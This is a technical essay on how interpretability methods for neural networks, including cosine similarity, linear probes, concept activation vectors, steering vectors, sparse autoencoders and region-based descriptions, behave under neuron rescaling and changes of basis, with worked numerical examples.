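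Neuron rescaling is the simplest way to change a ReLU network's activations without changing what it computes. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, define it as multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ. For a neuron with weights *w*, bias *b* and an outgoing weight *v*,

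(*v*/λ) · ReLU(λ*w* · *x* + λ*b*) = *v* · ReLU(*w* · *x* + *b*).

If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by λ > 0, its output becomes λ times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change. In PyTorch's InceptionV1, the same edit would multiply the γ and β of batch normalisation by λ. The borders between linear regions don't move, because λ(*w* · *x* + *b*) is zero exactly where *w* · *x* + *b* is. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved something close to the converse in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. For almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, the borders determine the hidden layers' weights and biases, except for each neuron's scale and the order of neurons within a layer. A neuron's scale is therefore an arbitrary result of training, and a good description of the network shouldn't depend on it.

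A change of basis is more general than neuron rescaling. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) replaces an activation vector *h* with *Dh*, where *D* is any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights *W* with *WD*⁻¹. The next layer then computes *WD*⁻¹*Dh* = *Wh*. Neuron rescaling is the case where *D* only multiplies each coordinate by a positive number. Most other choices of *D* produce negative numbers, which a ReLU layer can't output, so they amount to inserting an extra linear step.

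In a transformer with RMSNorm, a change of basis in the residual stream has to preserve length to keep the network's function the same, so it must be a rotation or a reflection. With LayerNorm, it must also leave the all-ones vector unchanged. An interpretability method's results therefore need to be unaffected by the scale of individual neurons in a ReLU layer and by rotations in a residual stream.

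Rescaling an activation vector by α in a frozen network may change the class, because no weights change to compensate. A description of what the network does with the vector should therefore be able to change too.

Moving an activation vector within one linear region also leaves the weights unchanged. The logits change, but the affine map that produces them, *Vh* + *a*, does not. A description of the map should therefore stay the same, while a description of the outcome, such as the predicted class, may have to change.

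### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity. Suppose a layer of two neurons outputs (1, 1) for one image and (1, 0) for another, and a neuron in the next layer weights the two outputs by 2 and 3. Its weighted sums are 5 and 2, and the cosine similarity of the vectors is 0.71. If we multiply the first neuron's output by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, 0) and the weights become 0.2 and 3. The weighted sums stay the same, but the cosine similarity rises to 0.995. Using a factor of 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.10. Someone who judged by cosine similarity would call the images nearly identical in one network and nearly unrelated in the other, although both networks compute the same function.

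Cain gives the general formula. After a change of basis, the cosine similarity of *u* and *v* is

*u*ᵀ*Gv* / (√(*u*ᵀ*Gu*) · √(*v*ᵀ*Gv*)), with *G* = *D*ᵀ*D*.

In the example, *G* multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 1, which gives 100/(√101 × 10), or 0.995.

Cain tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by an average of 0.13 in the digits network and 0.05 in the convolutional network. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after the change, and found a Jaccard overlap of 0.72 in both networks. This means that the two lists shared about 8.4 of ten neighbours, so about 16% changed. Cain gives the figure as 28%, but Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by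 the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, not by ten.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that cosine similarities between learned embeddings can be arbitrary, because some training objectives leave the scale of each dimension free. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to those objectives and argues that this freedom disappears if training forces every embedding to have length 1. That is a fair reply for embeddings trained that way, but ordinary training doesn't constrain a classifier's hidden layers like this.

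*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) lists the transformations that leave cosine similarity unchanged, which are rotations and multiplying every vector by the same number. Cosine similarity therefore suits a transformer's residual stream, where the choice of rotation is arbitrary, better than a ReLU layer. In a ReLU layer with biases after it, cosine similarity depends on the scale of individual neurons, which is arbitrary because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. It also ignores the length of the whole vector, which can change the class.

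Cain suggests correcting for rescaling by whitening the activations, which means multiplying them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. Cosine similarity between whitened activations is the same whatever basis the network started in, but it depends on the dataset, and the inverse doesn't exist if a neuron is always off. Researchers can instead weight each neuron by its effect on the next layer, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does to decide which neurons to prune. Ranking neurons by the variance of their activations is unreliable because rescaling a neuron by λ multiplies its variance by λ². Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights cancels this factor. In the example, multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives (2, 3) and (2, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.55 at every λ.

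### Linear probes

A linear probe computes the score *p* · *h* + *c* and classifies a concept as present if the score is positive. If someone rescales a neuron by λ, dividing the probe's weight on that neuron by λ gives the same scores as before. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach is therefore invariant. A trained probe's accuracy may still change, because training usually penalises large weights, and a neuron with larger activations needs a smaller weight.

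Rescaling the activation vector *h* by α changes the probe's score from *p* · *h* + *c* to α(*p* · *h*) + *c*. If *p* · *h* is 3 and *c* is −2, the score is 1 at α = 1 and −0.5 at α = 0.5, so the probe's answer changes at α = 2/3. The constant *c* has the same effect as a bias in the network, but the probe's training fits it to labelled examples, so there is no reason to expect the probe's answer and the network's prediction to change at the same α.

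Removing the probe's constant *c*, or dividing each vector by its norm before scoring it, makes the probe's answer the same at every α. Aparin and Gaintseva found that this division reduced the accuracy of language-model probes by almost nothing, and rotations don't change the norm. In a ReLU layer, though, the norm depends on the scale of every neuron. Normalising (1, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71), but if the first neuron's scale grows tenfold, the vector becomes (10, 1) and normalises to (0.995, 0.10). Because the divisor differs from one vector to the next, adjusting the weights can't fully undo this unless *c* is zero.

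### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. The usual method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that contain a concept from those of images that don't, and uses the classifier's weight vector as the concept's direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this vector scales the wrong way. If a neuron's activations grow by a factor γ, dividing its weight by γ keeps the classifier's scores the same, since (*w*/γ)(γ*a*) = *wa*, but the change that the concept causes in that neuron grows by γ.

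Their alternative starts from the activations. It fits each neuron's activation as a linear function of the concept label, which for a concept that is either present or absent reduces to a difference of averages:

*h*ᵖᵃᵗ = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

This pattern-based vector scales by γ along with the activations. Suppose a concept raises two neurons by 2 each, and the classifier's weights are (1, 1). The difference of averages is (2, 2), which points in the same direction as the weights. If the first neuron's activations grow tenfold, the difference of averages becomes (20, 2) and the classifier's weights become (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors drops from 1 to about 0.2, an angle of about 79 degrees.

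Researchers commonly use these vectors in TCAV, a test of whether a class depends on a concept. For each image, they take the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient, the rate at which the class's logit rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the result is positive. Suppose the gradient for one image is (2, −1). The pattern-based vector (2, 2) gives 4 − 2 = 2. After the tenfold rescaling, the gradient is (0.2, −1) and the pattern-based vector is (20, 2), so the result is still 2. The classifier's vector changes from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1), and its result changes from 2 − 1 = 1 to 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. For this image, the classifier's vector would therefore indicate that the concept supports the class in one version of the network and counts against it in the other.

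To compare the methods on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts whose true directions they could work out, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. In VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers on three datasets. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to ignore the timestamps. Before fine-tuning, an attribution method assigned 62% of the network's evidence to the timestamp. Afterwards, it assigned 26% when the fine-tuning used the pattern-based vector and between 54% and 60% when it used one of four kinds of classifier. In ResNet-18, the correction lowered accuracy on clean skin images from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to no lower than 82% with the others.

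Classifier-based vectors remain better for deciding whether an image contains a concept, which is what they are trained to do. A difference of average activations is suited to moving activations. Neither kind of vector shows how far researchers can move an activation before the result stops making sense.

### Steering vectors

The TCAV arithmetic works because a change of basis turns the gradient *J* into *JD*⁻¹ and a displacement *v* into *Dv*, so their product *Jv* stays the same. When *J* covers all the logits, it is a matrix, and *Jv* is the first-order change in the logits from adding *v* to the activations. Many different vectors can produce the same change, which makes it hard to learn a concept's direction from a steering experiment.

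Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output when the steering strength is small. Suppose *J* is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the steered activations. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so steering with *v* + *v*₀ changes the output in the same way as steering with *v*. A steering vector's length is also arbitrary unless the strength *m* is fixed, because doubling *v* and halving *m* gives the same edit.

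Researchers tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector barely changed how strongly the text showed the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. A separate test with 50 random directions gave somewhat larger differences, up to 0.29, for three of the ten combinations of trait and model. The researchers also compared two standard ways of extracting a steering vector. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

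The proof is stronger than the experiments. The random vectors had length 1, which is a small change if the steering vector or the activations are much longer. Larger random turns sharply raised the loss in Vardhan and Teja's experiments. The main effect sizes also compare one steering vector with another, so two vectors that both steer weakly would pass this test even if they pointed in opposite directions.

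The proof means that a successful steering experiment shows only that the vector belongs to a large set of vectors that work equally well, so it does not identify a unique direction for the concept. To single out one of them, researchers need another criterion, such as requiring the vector to lie among the activation differences that real inputs produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder computes a weighted sum plus a bias for each feature, *a*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ, and then switches most features off. A ReLU autoencoder keeps the positive values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes newer types, including JumpReLU autoencoders, which keep *a*ᵢ only if it exceeds a learned threshold τᵢ, and TopK autoencoders, which keep the *k* largest values. Rescaling the activation vector *h* by α makes the sum α(*w*ᵢ · *h*) + *b*ᵢ, so the list of active features can change.

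In a made-up autoencoder, the features fur, spots and grass have weighted sums of 6, 4 and 3 and biases of −3, 0 and −1. The JumpReLU version uses a threshold of 2.5 for every feature, and the TopK version keeps one feature.

| α | *a* for fur, spots, grass | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 0.5 | spots, grass | none | spots |
| 1 | 3, 4, 2 | fur, spots, grass | fur, spots | spots |
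| 2 | 9, 8, 5 | fur, spots, grass | fur, spots, grass | fur |

The direction of *h* is the same in every row, but the descriptions differ. Without the biases, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders would list the same features at every α, and only the JumpReLU list would change. The thresholds come from training on ordinary activations, so the list can change without a change in the network's behaviour.

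An autoencoder with "TopK" in its name can behave like a JumpReLU one, with more features switching on as α grows, if it uses a fixed threshold after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes BatchTopK, which picks the largest values across a whole batch during training but applies one fixed threshold afterwards. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), released TopK autoencoders also come with a fixed threshold.

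The same paper reports that, in the SAEBench collection, the TopK and standard ReLU autoencoders first subtract a learned constant vector from *h*, while the JumpReLU ones don't. In autoencoders that subtract a constant, multiplying *h* by α doesn't simply make every feature α times as strong, for the reason Yao and colleagues gave.

Rescaling inside an autoencoder can also cause problems. Training a ReLU autoencoder penalises the sum of the feature strengths, and the autoencoder could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every feature's output vector to match. Anthropic's researchers prevented this by fixing the output vectors at length 1. The standard ReLU autoencoders in SAEBench for the small model Pythia-160m, however, have output vectors with lengths from 0.45 to 0.74, so strengths are comparable across features only after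 each is multiplied by the length of its output vector.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise the squared distance between an activation vector and its reconstruction. A rotation doesn't change this distance, so a rotated autoencoder fits rotated activations equally well. But if rescaling makes a neuron's activations ten times larger, the same relative error on that neuron counts a hundred times as much, and training would probably find different features. Like cosine similarity, sparse autoencoders therefore suit residual streams better than ReLU layers.

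Autoencoders can be made fully scale-invariant. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training autoencoders on raw Gemma-2-2B activations became unstable in deeper layers, largely because the scale of the activations varied so much with depth. The researchers instead divided each vector by its root mean square, which keeps its direction, and the original scale can be recovered from the divisor. Such an autoencoder gives the same features for *h* and α*h*. This is sensible in a transformer, whose next block also discards the vector's length, but in InceptionV1 the features would lose the length, which helps determine the class.

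### Clusters of spline codes

Black and colleagues proposed grouping activations by their spline codes, which record which later neurons are on. They clustered codes from GPT2-small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, and measured the distance between two codes by the number of digits that differ. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and another in a later layer grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. They were mildly surprised that this worked, since a code of ones and zeros seems to contain no magnitudes. They explained that each digit records which side of a border the vector lies on, so a whole code confines the vector to a small region.

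Spline codes pass the tests that cosine similarity fails. Neither neuron rescaling nor a change of basis that the next layer undoes moves the region borders, so the codes stay the same. Rescaling a vector by α changes its code only when the vector crosses a border.

The class can change within a region, however, so two vectors with identical codes can belong to different classes. Rolnick and Körding mention that neighbouring regions with different codes can also share one linear function if a whole layer outputs zeros for some inputs. Counting digits also gives every neuron the same weight, including neurons with almost no effect on the output. Black and colleagues suggest comparing the regions' matrices *V* by summing the squared differences between their entries. But that sum depends on the scale of the neurons in the layer under study, so it would need the same kind of correction as cosine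 similarity.

A more practical drawback of clustering is that it puts each activation vector in only one group. A dictionary of features can describe a photograph as fur plus grass, but clustering needs a single cluster for the combination. The experiments also did not show that directions are unnecessary. Most of the directions found by matrix factorisation in GPT2-small and InceptionV1 had a single meaning, and the researchers concluded that some directions are coherent across all the regions of a layer.

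### Regions with a centre and limits

Some methods from 2026 describe where a concept's activations lie, including how far they are from the origin. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits each concept with a shape called a capsule. Its axis is the average direction of the concept's activation vectors. Its span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between any of those vectors and the axis, and its norm band runs from the smallest norm to the largest. If the band is 15 to 25, a vector inside the capsule with a norm of 20 can be rescaled by any factor from 0.75 to 1.25 and stay inside. This is close to the distribution of validity that Black and colleagues wanted.

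Tang and colleagues tested capsules on held-out examples and compared them with simpler shapes. Coverage is the share of held-out examples of a concept that fall inside its shape. Separation is the share of examples inside the shape that have the concept. Half of all the examples have the concept, so a separation of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Shape | Coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule (direction and norm) | 0.943 | 0.583 |
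| Cone (direction only) | 0.975 | 0.578 |
| Norm band only | 0.962 | 0.514 |

Adding the norm band to the cone excluded about 3% of genuine examples and barely improved the separation. Norms carry little information about which concept is present, as the probes on norms also suggested. The band can still be used to flag vectors longer than any the researchers saw. But Tang and colleagues did not test whether a model behaves differently outside the band, and the ends of the band depend only on the shortest and longest vectors among 50 examples.

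Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the whole activation space into thousands of overlapping clouds, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. Each vector in cloud *k* has the form

*h* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of the cloud and the ten columns of *W*ₖ are the main directions in which its members vary. They fitted up to 32,000 clouds to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clouds covered a single word, such as "in", and others a broad theme, such as films or emotions.

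The individual columns of *W*ₖ have no meaning, because rotating them among themselves gives exactly the same cloud. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace that the columns span as the unit, which applies the rule about equal computations to the method itself. In tests of locating where a model stores a piece of information, the clouds outperformed a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks. Moving activations towards a cloud's centre also steered the models better than using autoencoder features in most settings, often scoring about twice as high.

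The steering formula (1 − *t*)*h* + *t*μ, with *t* between 0 and 1, always gives a point on the line segment between the original vector *h* and μ, the centre of a region that the model uses. Adding *m* · *v* does not constrain the result in this way.

Because the clouds have fixed locations, rescaling a vector can move it from one to another. It can also move the vector far from every cloud, which the assignment alone doesn't show because a vector's shares among the clouds always add up to 1. Suppose that, along one ray, clouds are centred at norms of 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. A vector of norm 20 that is doubled to 40 still belongs almost entirely to the second cloud, although it is now 20 standard deviations from the centre. The total density of the mixture at that point would be practically zero, so that is the number to report.

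This model also has the opposite symmetry from a sparse autoencoder. It assumes that noise is independent across coordinates. Rescaling one neuron only rescales its noise, so a refitted model fits equally well. A rotation mixes the coordinates and makes their noise correlated, which violates that assumption. In a residual stream, the clouds may therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of basis. Refitting the model to rotated activations would show how much.

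### A direction with a range

Some methods describe α*h* the same way as *h* for every positive α. If the network classifies *h* as a cougar and 2*h* as a cheetah, such a method gives both the same description, so the description can't determine the class. This applies to any method that uses only direction, including cosine similarity and probes or autoencoders trained on normalised vectors. A method that gives every length a different meaning would be no better, because it would distinguish vectors that the network treats the same way.

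A description can avoid both problems by giving a direction and the range of α over which it holds. In the made-up network whose classification changed from cougar to cheetah, the description of (2, 1) would be "cougar, up to 1.6 times this length".

Researchers should state the range in terms of α, not as a norm. Scaling the first neuron of that network by 10 and adjusting the next weights to compensate changes the vector to (20, 1) and raises its norm from 2.2 to 20. The class still changes at α = 1.6, because the modified network gives the same logits as the original at every α. The same holds for any change of basis that the next layer undoes. A norm band such as a capsule's remains valid under rotations but not under neuron rescaling, so it is safer to use in a residual stream than in InceptionV1.

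The range of lengths over which a vector keeps its class describes the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show which lengths real inputs produce. In the cougar network, a vector 1.5 times as long as any that photographs produce might keep its class, but this wouldn't mean that it represents a cougar. A vector of ordinary length might also be just short of the length at which its class changes. A full description would give both ranges.

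For a whole activation vector, the range of α that preserves the class is easy to find by running the later layers at a few dozen values of α. The range is harder to find for a single feature because, as Black and colleagues point out, each combination of features in superposition pushes a different set of later neurons over their thresholds. How far the fur feature can be scaled before the class changes therefore depends on whether the grass feature is also present. Black and colleagues expected that researchers could assign a feature a single range only by assuming that the inputs never cause enough interference between features to matter.
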